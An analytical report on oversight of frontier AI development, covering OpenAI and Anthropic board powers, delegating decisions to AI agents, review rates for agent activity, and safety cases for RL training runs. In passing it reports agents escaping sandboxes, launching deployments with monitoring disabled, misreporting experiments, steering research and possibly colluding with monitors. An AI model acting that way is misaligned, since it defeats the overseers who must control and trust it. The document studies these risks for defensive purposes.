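The dispute over versions of GPT-4 is more serious because a review body existed. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to approve releases. Altman told directors in late 2022 that the panel had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, according to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of him. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Directors also learned from an employee that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Hagey writes that Altman later told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the panel's review. Murati asked the general counsel, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

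If these accounts are accurate, the Indian test was a bypass in the first sense, because the companies evaded an existing review rule. The two additions without approval and GPT-4 Turbo may have been bypasses of the same kind, but an honest mistake about what the panel had approved, or whether its approval was required, would also explain them. Some of the evidence is second-hand. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board, confirmed in October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He said that much of its material came from Murati and that he had relied too readily on what others told him.

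The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for his return. He returned as chief executive within five days, TIME reports, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned. According to Inside Philanthropy, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, is the only member of that board who still has a seat.

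A law firm hired by the new board reviewed the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The company has cited this finding in reply to Toner. The dismissal doesn't fit any of the three senses of bypass, because the directors made the decision themselves and then could not sustain it.

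All these episodes concern releases or Altman's candour, and none of the accounts describes a dispute over whether to start a training run. Directors who had not known about ChatGPT could at least find out once millions of people began using it. If management had started a large training run without telling them, they might not have found out for months.

### How far the Safety and Security Committee's power reaches

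OpenAI announced a new safety committee in May 2024, in the same post that disclosed it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024), Altman was a member, and the committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards and make recommendations. Its advice came too late to affect whether or how that training run began, which is a bypass in the third sense.

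Altman left the committee when OpenAI reorganised it that September. It is now the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can observe all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the most precise public description of the SSC's powers.

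The SSC oversees safety processes for both "model development and deployment". It can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit that release. OpenAI also promised it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. Whether the SSC can stop a training run from starting probably depends on that promise. Since the SSC oversees development, it could argue that starting a dangerous run is an action relating to safety. Management could reply that the SSC reviews general practices and that the agreement expressly lets it halt only releases. A separate contract between the Foundation and the PBC was supposed to define the approval right, but OpenAI has not published it.

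The agreement also lists six actions for which the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval, including changing the mission, selling the company and creating new shares that carry votes for directors. These requirements protect the Foundation's control of the company, but they do not cover training runs or compute contracts.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the company. Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit weakens that claim. He said that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Nobody has disclosed which models these were or how long the delays lasted. InfoCom reports that the SSC has the final say on releasing models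 such as Astra and that, as of September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents. It is also not known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. Under the agreement with California, however, the PBC must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The directors can therefore use the agreement to get more staff for the SSC if it has too few.

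The SSC gained an expert in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

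His appointment may also reduce the overlap between the two boards. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the PBC's board. If Christiano stays off that board, OpenAI has met the promise as Delaware worded it. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

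### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic has a more conventional board but an unusual way of choosing it. In 2023 the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic. Under the schedule TIME described in 2024, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, two from July of that year and three from November. The Trust also receives advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A large enough training run might qualify, but notice alone would not let the Trust block it.

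Directors elected by the Trust still owe duties to shareholders. When investors asked in November 2023 whether Anthropic could go through a crisis like OpenAI's, Israel assured them that it couldn't, partly because of those duties. The same duties may make directors less likely to stop a dangerous project under heavy commercial pressure. A supermajority of shareholders can also rewrite the Trust's rules without its consent, although Amazon and Google, which had together invested about $6 billion, held no voting shares at the time.

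Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force until February 2026, required an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve relevant training and deployment decisions. The board approved the policy itself and received reports on capabilities and safeguards. The Trust received the same reports, and the company told it about decisions to deploy before acting on them.

| Body | Release | Start of a training run |
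|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Can halt it | Can review development processes; approval right unclear |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Acts through the SSC | Can remove the PBC's directors; no known right to approve runs |
| Anthropic's board | General legal authority; receives reports | General legal authority; no known vote reserved to it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Informed beforehand under version 2.2; no known veto | Elects directors; notice of major actions |

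Either company's board could order management not to start a training run, since the law gives it authority over the whole business. But a board can't object to a plan it doesn't know about, and neither company is known to require management to bring every large training run to the board.

### What twelve safety frameworks say about boards

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

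On board-level risk committees, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. OpenAI's score is based on a passage in its *Preparedness Framework* that lets the SSC review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse a decision. The study counts three companies with this kind of oversight but notes that Anthropic has no designated risk committee, so a stricter count would be two. On oversight by a body outside the board, Anthropic scored highest, at 75%, because of the Trust, and ten companies scored zero.

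The companies did better on rules for go/no-go decisions about development and deployment, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Their frameworks are more likely to explain how management decides than who can overrule it. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit, which in other industries gives directors information that doesn't depend on the managers responsible for the project.

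These scores measure what companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse. Google's parent company has an audit committee, whether or not Google DeepMind's framework mentions it. But xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers acknowledge both problems, and also disclose that SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42.

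Some of the documents have also changed. The researchers scored Anthropic on version 2.2, before the company dropped its promise to pause, a change it explained at length. In May, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk under European rules. In August, OpenAI announced that it would also update the *Preparedness Framework*, which still described the company as it was before the restructuring. The 2025 scores are therefore a baseline, and the new texts would have to be scored to show whether the boards' role has grown or shrunk.

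### A model list of reserved matters

Directors can make a decision a reserved matter, which management may not settle without their vote. Companies already do this for acquisitions and large loans. A developer of frontier models could do the same for six technical commitments. The thresholds below are suggestions that each company would have to adjust to its size.

| Reserved matter | When directors vote | What they need to see |
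|---|---|---|
| Compute contract with non-cancellable payments above 10% of annual revenue | Before signature | Exit terms; the training runs it assumes |
| Pre-training run using more than twice the FLOP of any earlier run | Before the start | Forecast capabilities; security plan; conditions for stopping |
| Architecture or training method expected to make a model substantially harder to monitor | Before its use in a large run | Results from small models; the case for a more readable design |
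| Restart of a large run after a security breach or a Critical finding | Before the restart | Cause, repair and test results |
| Publication of the weights of a highly capable model | Before release | Evidence on misuse, including after further training |
| Weaker conditions for pausing or for safeguards | Before the change takes effect | Old and new text; written objections from safety staff |

Small experiments, ordinary bug fixes and every emergency stop stay with management. A committee such as the SSC could vote on the board's behalf. The five-day deadline suggested earlier for restarts would apply to everything except publication and run from the day the committee receives complete papers.

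Applied to OpenAI's recent history, the list would probably have required votes on Astra's compute contracts, pre-training run and recurrent depth, and on the restarts of August and October 2026. It would not have required a vote on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released from its own servers. Addressing the complaints of 2022 and 2023 would require a separate rule that directors be told about important releases beforehand.

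### Expertise, time, information and staying power

Few directors could check the design of a training run themselves, but the law allows them to rely in good faith on officers and outside experts, as the directors of a drug company do when they approve a large trial. They have to judge how much risk the company should accept and what a delay is worth. The board still needs a member who can tell when an expert is avoiding a question. Kolter and Christiano can presumably do this at OpenAI, and a board without such a member should appoint one before it adopts the list.

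The time votes take is a weaker objection, because the list covers so few decisions. A company that signed two large compute contracts, started two very large runs and stopped one of them might need five to eight votes a year. Suppose a five-day wait for a vote costs $100 million ($20 million a day), and the vote might catch a flaw that would otherwise waste a $2 billion run. The wait saves money on average if the chance of catching such a flaw is above 5% (100 million ÷ 2 billion). If the committee reads the papers while engineers are still preparing the run, the delay costs almost nothing.

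The hardest problem is getting accurate information to directors. Managers who want to start a run also write the papers that recommend it, and they can give directors too favourable a picture without lying. At Blue Bell, the bad test results existed but never reached the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could send its opinion and any dissents directly to the committee, unedited by management. Committee members could also interview engineers alone. But directors will still miss anything the engineers haven't understood, as they would have in May 2026.

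A vote can also make matters worse. If directors approve a run after reading a one-sided paper, the business judgment rule probably protects them, and management can tell critics that the board agreed. Most directors of OpenAI's PBC also sit on the Foundation's board, and two who joined both boards in 2026 lead companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The company should therefore record the reasons for each vote and any conflicts of interest, so that an attorney general or a later board can examine them.

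The events of 2023 raise the question of whether directors can hold out against investors and staff. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both voted to dismiss Altman, later concluded that self-regulation would prove "unenforceable", especially under immense profit incentives. But postponing a training run by two weeks threatens investors and staff far less than dismissing a popular chief executive, and Kolter's testimony suggests that a company will accept a limited refusal. Pressure on the board may grow if OpenAI lists its shares, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

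Directors also need protection against losing the power after they first use it. OpenAI must already tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority. If OpenAI made the list part of that authority, management could not remove an item without giving that notice. The SSC could begin with restarts after a security breach, because these are plainly safety decisions and its existing approval right may well cover them.

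## Letting AI agents make development decisions

Directors who vote on a training run rely on papers from management, and managers increasingly rely on work by AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. A company can reserve all formal approval of a run for humans and still leave most of the judgement to agents if the approvers no longer examine what they sign.

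### Execution, review and decision-making

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al.), a November 2026 report from the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between handing over execution, review and decision-making. Execution is the work itself, such as writing code, filtering training data or supplying the rewards in an RL run. Review means checking that work for quality and signs of harmful behaviour.

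Decision-making covers setting research direction and authorisation. Setting research direction means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if the decision were wrong, such as starting a costly pre-training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents.

An agent that sets research direction can't start a large run, but it influences which options reach the person who authorises it. Suppose an agent tests twelve architectures and brings the best two to the chief scientist. If both make the model's reasoning harder to read, he can pick one or refuse both, but he may never learn that a more readable design came a close third. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent might steer research this way deliberately. An agent that was only looking for the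 cheapest design could have the same effect.

Companies hand over more work because people slow the agents down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as its model Claude writes more code. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 for execution, 15 for review and 5 for approvals. If agents make execution twenty times faster, the project takes 24 days. If they also cut review to 1 day, it takes 10. Abolishing human approval would then save half the project's time, up from 5% originally. The pressure to delegate approval therefore grows as companies automate everything else. It should be weakest for pre-training runs, which last so long that five days make little difference.

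### How far the handover has gone

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic rates its own research tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, writes Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. The figure is for August. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", meaning that it does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

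At the "leads" level, an agent completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment. The rating doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures how much of a task the agent completes, and a person still approves the result. Later in the report, they describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the handover and state that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

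That reassurance rests largely on the companies' own policies and statements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". It adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produce. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These figures suggest that agents still depend on people, but text volume is a poor measure of influence, since a plan for a large run may fit on one page.

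Outside checks on such claims have been limited. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research. A staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because its sample was small and its questions were coarse. Anthropic's newer index uses a different method, so this criticism doesn't directly apply to it. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

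### How much agent activity people review

According to the Apollo report, people review less than 0.01% of agent activity inside the companies. The report also includes two narrower estimates, one of them far lower.

| Estimate | Basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% overall | A cautious ceiling on the company estimates | Counts only dedicated safety review |
| 0.001–0.01% at OpenAI | Inference from the company's voluntary reporting | Covers coding agents; counts cases sent on for review |
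| 0.00005–0.0001% at Anthropic | Calculation from three published figures | Covers only the most-used internal platform |

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, the records of what its agents did. Its monitoring system flags about 100,000 of them a week, which the company describes as one or two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 million and 100 million a week. People look at about 50 a week, or one in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues' arithmetic is correct, but the result is an order-of-magnitude estimate because all three inputs are rounded and come from two separate Anthropic publications.

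These figures cover only safety staff who look for misbehaviour, not engineers who read the code their own agents hand in, so people may see some of the other 99.99%. Reviewing a tiny share would also do little harm if the automated filters reliably picked out the worst cases. More worryingly, only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts reaches a person at Anthropic. The company admits that it has not extensively evaluated how AI summarises the flagged cases or how people review them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

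### How a human approval can become empty

Agents can produce far more work than anyone can read. OpenAI ran about 10,000 of them for 88 hours to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the output full-time. Software could verify that proof, but no program can verify that a training plan is safe.

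Agents also act faster than people respond. When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through the DNS flaw in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after the review began. At 50 flags a week, reviewers would need 100 weeks to check an incident that produced 5,000, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI found that a risk score may arrive after staff have already approved and merged the agent's code, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026).

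The same researchers point out that an agent submits its code with its own account of what it did and why. Reviewers read the account first and tend to accept it, which makes their review less independent. Over months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the agents' code and tests, so a consistent blind spot can end up in the tests meant to catch it.

Expertise is only partial protection. In a study described in The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance, and the six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six is a small group, and cancer screening differs from approving a training run, but the result is a reason not to assume that senior researchers will notice what a summary leaves out.

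Sometimes the approver can't assess the proposal. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on AI agents that help to develop AI, the researchers kept their authority, but each decision came to depend on a chain of agent work too long for one person to inspect closely. They fear that people may become reviewers who can only say "yes", and that human involvement could then act as a placebo. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their agent had secretly been told to favour. Judging the agents' influence would also require knowing how often people choose the same options unaided, which would be about half the time if there were two equally attractive options.

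To avoid this, the chief scientist could pick some of the experiments behind a proposal at random and have staff repeat them without seeing the agent's notes. If the agent had misreported 10% of a large set of experiments, repeating five would expose at least one false result 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and repeating twenty would do so 88% of the time. The check is practical if most of the experiments are small, as they usually are when researchers compare designs.

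### A list of decisions that agents may not make

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose which decisions they will not delegate to agents, however capable the agents become. Their examples include approving a large pre-training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, building further on a particular checkpoint, and weakening the oversight of agents. They want an American standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a common reporting standard. The standard would reveal whether a company has such limits but would not forbid delegation.

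Companies have not yet made clear commitments about which decisions require human approval. In its November filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it was considering human review and approval of "certain decisions", without saying which. Until a company lists those decisions, a manager can let an agent approve a larger experiment without breaking a rule.

The list should also name a responsible person for each decision. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis found no publicly named owner for several important tasks, including pausing or restricting a model. If nobody clearly owns a decision, staff may let an agent make it just because the agent already runs the system involved.

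The item on weakening oversight is the hardest to enforce because oversight often weakens in small steps. Help Net Security reports that exceptions to permissions pile up and that staff drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each change seems sensible, and none looks like a decision for the chief scientist. A company could require a person to compare the old and new rules side by side every month and approve the accumulated changes.

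Pistillo and colleagues also suggest reserving for humans the decision to shut down agents or training runs. This would be a mistake if it meant that only a person could stop a run, because stopping a run needs much less review than restarting it. But a misaligned agent that can stop runs might interrupt safety experiments, so people should see a record of every automatic stop.

Companies would also report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision. OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled, which would be a breach if the list of reserved decisions included weakening oversight. These reports would show whether agents keep to the limits, although a company that reports no breaches may have failed to detect them.

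### Testing the people who approve

A list can't show whether approvers form their own judgement. To find out, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the approvers reject. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays for the same purpose, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the testers already know. Apollo Research has run similar tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it reports finding no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Apollo may gain business if such tests become standard, which is a reason to have others design them too.

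Suppose managers at a company receive 1,000 proposals from AI agents in a year, for example to enlarge an experiment or to continue training from a certain checkpoint. Testers have planted 40 flawed proposals among them, and the managers reject 30 of those 40, or 75%. This shows that the managers don't approve everything. But with only 40 test cases, the underlying rate at which they catch flaws like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.

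Managers who rejected three quarters of all proposals at random would also score about 75%, so the score alone doesn't show that they can tell flawed proposals from sound ones. The testers also need to know how many of the other 960 proposals the managers turned down. If it was 48, or 5%, the managers were clearly responding to the flaws. The managers should also have to give reasons, since they might reject a flawed plan because of its cost and never notice the flaw.

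The result also doesn't show how many real flaws got through. If 2% of the 960 genuine proposals were flawed, there were about 19, and managers who caught three quarters of them would have approved about 5. If 10% were flawed, managers would have approved 24 at the same catch rate. Real flaws may also be subtler than the ones the testers thought of. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

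The biggest decisions are too rare to test this way. A company might start two or three large pre-training runs a year, and testers can't submit a fake plan for a $2 billion run without approvers noticing. They could instead hold exercises with altered versions of old plans. If approvers rejected three out of four, the score would again be 75%, but the plausible range would be 30% to 95%.

The test is more useful for tracking change. If the managers reject 30 of 40 planted proposals one year and 12 of 40 the next, after a more persuasive agent has started writing the proposals, something has gone wrong. Testers must withdraw any planted proposal that is approved before anyone acts on it.

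### Whether automated review would do better

Automated review may well catch more errors than people do. According to Raj, Anthropic's online monitor checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. No human team could check a billion decisions in a month, so replacing automated monitors with people would probably let many more errors through.

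Whether people should still review alongside the monitors depends on which errors each misses. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws, and the monitor catches 90 while people catch 75. Together they catch 98 if people find 8 of the 10 that the monitor missed, but only 90 if people find none of those 10. Pistillo and colleagues would measure this by counting the planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. A company that wants to drop human review could publish that figure to support its case.

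A monitor's good record of catching ordinary mistakes is weaker evidence that it will catch deliberate deception. Monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A company that lets one AI system approve another's plan for a training run relies on both being aligned.

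Even if a monitor accurately estimates the danger of a run, a person still has to decide whether to authorise it and answer for that decision. Companies could let automated reviewers block proposals but not approve them, because a mistaken block would usually delay work by a few days, while a mistaken approval could start months of training on a flawed design. A named person could overrule a block by giving written reasons, so that a faulty monitor couldn't hold up research indefinitely.

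## Safety cases and outside assessors before and during training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe. A manager who has to give written reasons for overruling an automated monitor has begun to write one. Companies in several dangerous industries prepare safety cases before they run a plant or put an aircraft into service, and in September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for its reinforcement learning runs. A careless team can also write a persuasive safety case, so the value of a safety case depends on who checks it and what they can do if they disagree.

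### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company plans an RL run in which a model will attempt a million programming tasks inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with no route to the internet. The training team's safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this run, with these tasks and tools, the chance that an agent reaches the internet unnoticed is below 1% |
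| Argument | Agents will rarely try to escape; the sandbox will stop nearly all attempts; monitors will catch most of the rest |
| Evidence | Transcripts of earlier runs; attempts by staff and other models to break out; tests of the monitors on staged escapes |
| Lapse conditions | The team adds a tool; a checkpoint is much better at hacking than forecast; someone finds a new way out; a serious alert stays unexplained for 30 minutes |

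If agents try to escape once in every 100,000 tasks, there will be about 10 attempts. If the sandbox lets 1 in 100 through, the expected number of escapes is 0.1. If the monitors miss 1 in 20 of those, the expected number of unnoticed escapes is 0.005, so the chance of one is about 0.5% and the claim holds.

This calculation assumes that the monitors catch real escapes as often as staged ones, but an agent capable of escaping may also be good at hiding it. If the monitors missed half of the real escapes, the chance would rise to 5%, and the claim would be false even though every test result was accurate. The purpose of the argument is to set out in writing how the team gets from its results to its conclusion, because a reviewer can't find that weakness otherwise.

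If testers try to break out 300 times and fail every time, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed, but it learns little about kinds of attempt the testers never thought of.

The lapse conditions specify when staff should stop relying on the safety case, which would otherwise remain formally valid after the facts behind it had changed. The 30-minute condition resembles a rule OpenAI adopted in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), that rule applies to all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

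### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aerospace, carmaking, healthcare and the management of high-rise buildings later adopted them. They suit regulation in which the authority sets a goal and the operator has to show how it will meet that goal. Engineers are then free to find new solutions, but they also have to decide how to argue that those solutions work.

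Two papers brought the method to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. In the fourth kind, for much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

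Inability is the simplest of these arguments, but developers can no longer make it once their models become capable enough. OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, so it could hardly argue that Astra was too weak to break into a well-protected system. A safety case for training Astra's successors therefore has to rest on controls or trustworthiness, which are harder to test.

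Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on the safety of engineered systems, object that the AI literature uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case with the first design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights supply only part of the evidence. AI developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong.

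Feakins and colleagues say an earlier safety case could cover decisions such as changing pre-training to limit what a model learns about weapons, or choosing an architecture that performs better but obscures the model's written reasoning. If OpenAI had written such a case before pre-training Astra, when it could still choose another design, it would have had to explain how recurrent depth might affect supervision.

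They also oppose splitting the work into separate safety cases, such as one for pre-training alone, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. This seems right for the analysis but less so for approval, since a company can keep one document for a model's whole life and still require a new decision at each stage, based on the latest version.

Safety cases usually fail by becoming a formality that confirms what everyone already believes, which safety engineers call "paper safety." Britain's best-known example is the Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe.

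Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may well stop looking for dangers once its argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case grows out of a continuing search for hazards, so it should encourage teams to gather evidence. Both can be right, since a busy team is likely to use the method in the way Greenblatt criticizes even if it should use it as Feakins and colleagues describe.

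### What OpenAI proposed in September 2026

OpenAI published its proposal on 28 September, while its most capable models were still on hold. In it, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI wrote that full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability is unpredictably complex, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜淑情 interprets the requirement as covering the start of a run as well as its continuation.

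The training team would have to address three layers of protection. For alignment training, it would show that it had removed faulty tasks on which the model could earn rewards by cheating, and was tracking whether the model recognised tests and behaved differently in them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, to prevent accidental rewards that make written reasoning less reliable.

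Containment covers both the sandbox and the infrastructure around it. Staff would use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack these systems and every service a model could access during training, then fix the weaknesses they found. They would also store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. Monitoring has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

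A second staff member would then write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team would have to respond. After that, the case would go to several senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run.

This goes further than OpenAI's older frameworks on who decides. Giving each person a veto also catches more errors than a majority vote. If each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and they judge independently, at least one will notice it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of sound runs, together they will block about 14% of sound runs. In practice, three leaders who read the same document and want the same model are unlikely to judge independently, so the dissent report may do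 more good than the third veto.

None of the reviewers has stop power in the strict sense, since all of them work for the chief executive. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposes giving vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff as well, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. Under OpenAI's guidelines, internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee could see the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to verify it, but this access wouldn't by itself entitle them to reject it.

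The senior leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for responding to incidents. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that this would count in their performance reviews. OpenAI would also track where it had used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or to grade another model, so that it could undo the effects. If anyone discovered a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs would take effect immediately. After a serious incident, OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ended.

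The proposal is strong on containment, but it covers only RL training and not the commitments a company makes earlier. A company could follow every guideline and still choose, without any safety case, an architecture that made the monitoring layer much less useful. Feakins and colleagues would presumably see this as another example of splitting one system into parts.

OpenAI was already applying the guidelines when it published them. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. On oversight, the post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which doesn't guarantee that either body looks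 at every safety case.

### Evaluators, auditors and supervisors

Companies use several terms for the outsiders they give access to, and these terms can suggest more authority than the outsiders have. The table describes typical arrangements.

| | Evaluator | Auditor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Tests a model or a safeguard | Checks the company's claims or conduct against a standard | Decides whether an activity may continue |
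| Access | Whatever the test needs and the company grants | Records, systems and staff needed to verify the claims | Anything relevant, on demand |
| Funding | Grants, or the company | Usually the company | Ideally a levy or public money |
| Publication | As agreed with the company | A signed opinion, sometimes only for the board | Decisions and reasons |
| Stop power | None | None, but can refuse to sign | Yes |

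An auditor's refusal to sign matters only if the company needs the signature. A listed company needs signed accounts, so its financial auditor has influence even though it cannot close a factory. If an AI company needed a signed opinion to restart a training run, its auditor would have much the same effect as a supervisor.

Most outside work on AI so far has been evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's practice to GPT-4, when it began supporting independent evaluations of early checkpoints before deployment and let outside teams use their own methods. Such tests usually come too late to affect how the company trains the model.

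### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company for a long period can notice things that nobody thought to include in a test.

Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR's staff would get "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except in categories it considers likely to leak, such as model architectures. The exception protects trade secrets, but it also keeps the evaluators from learning which architecture Anthropic has committed to, and that choice can determine how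 well anyone can supervise the model.

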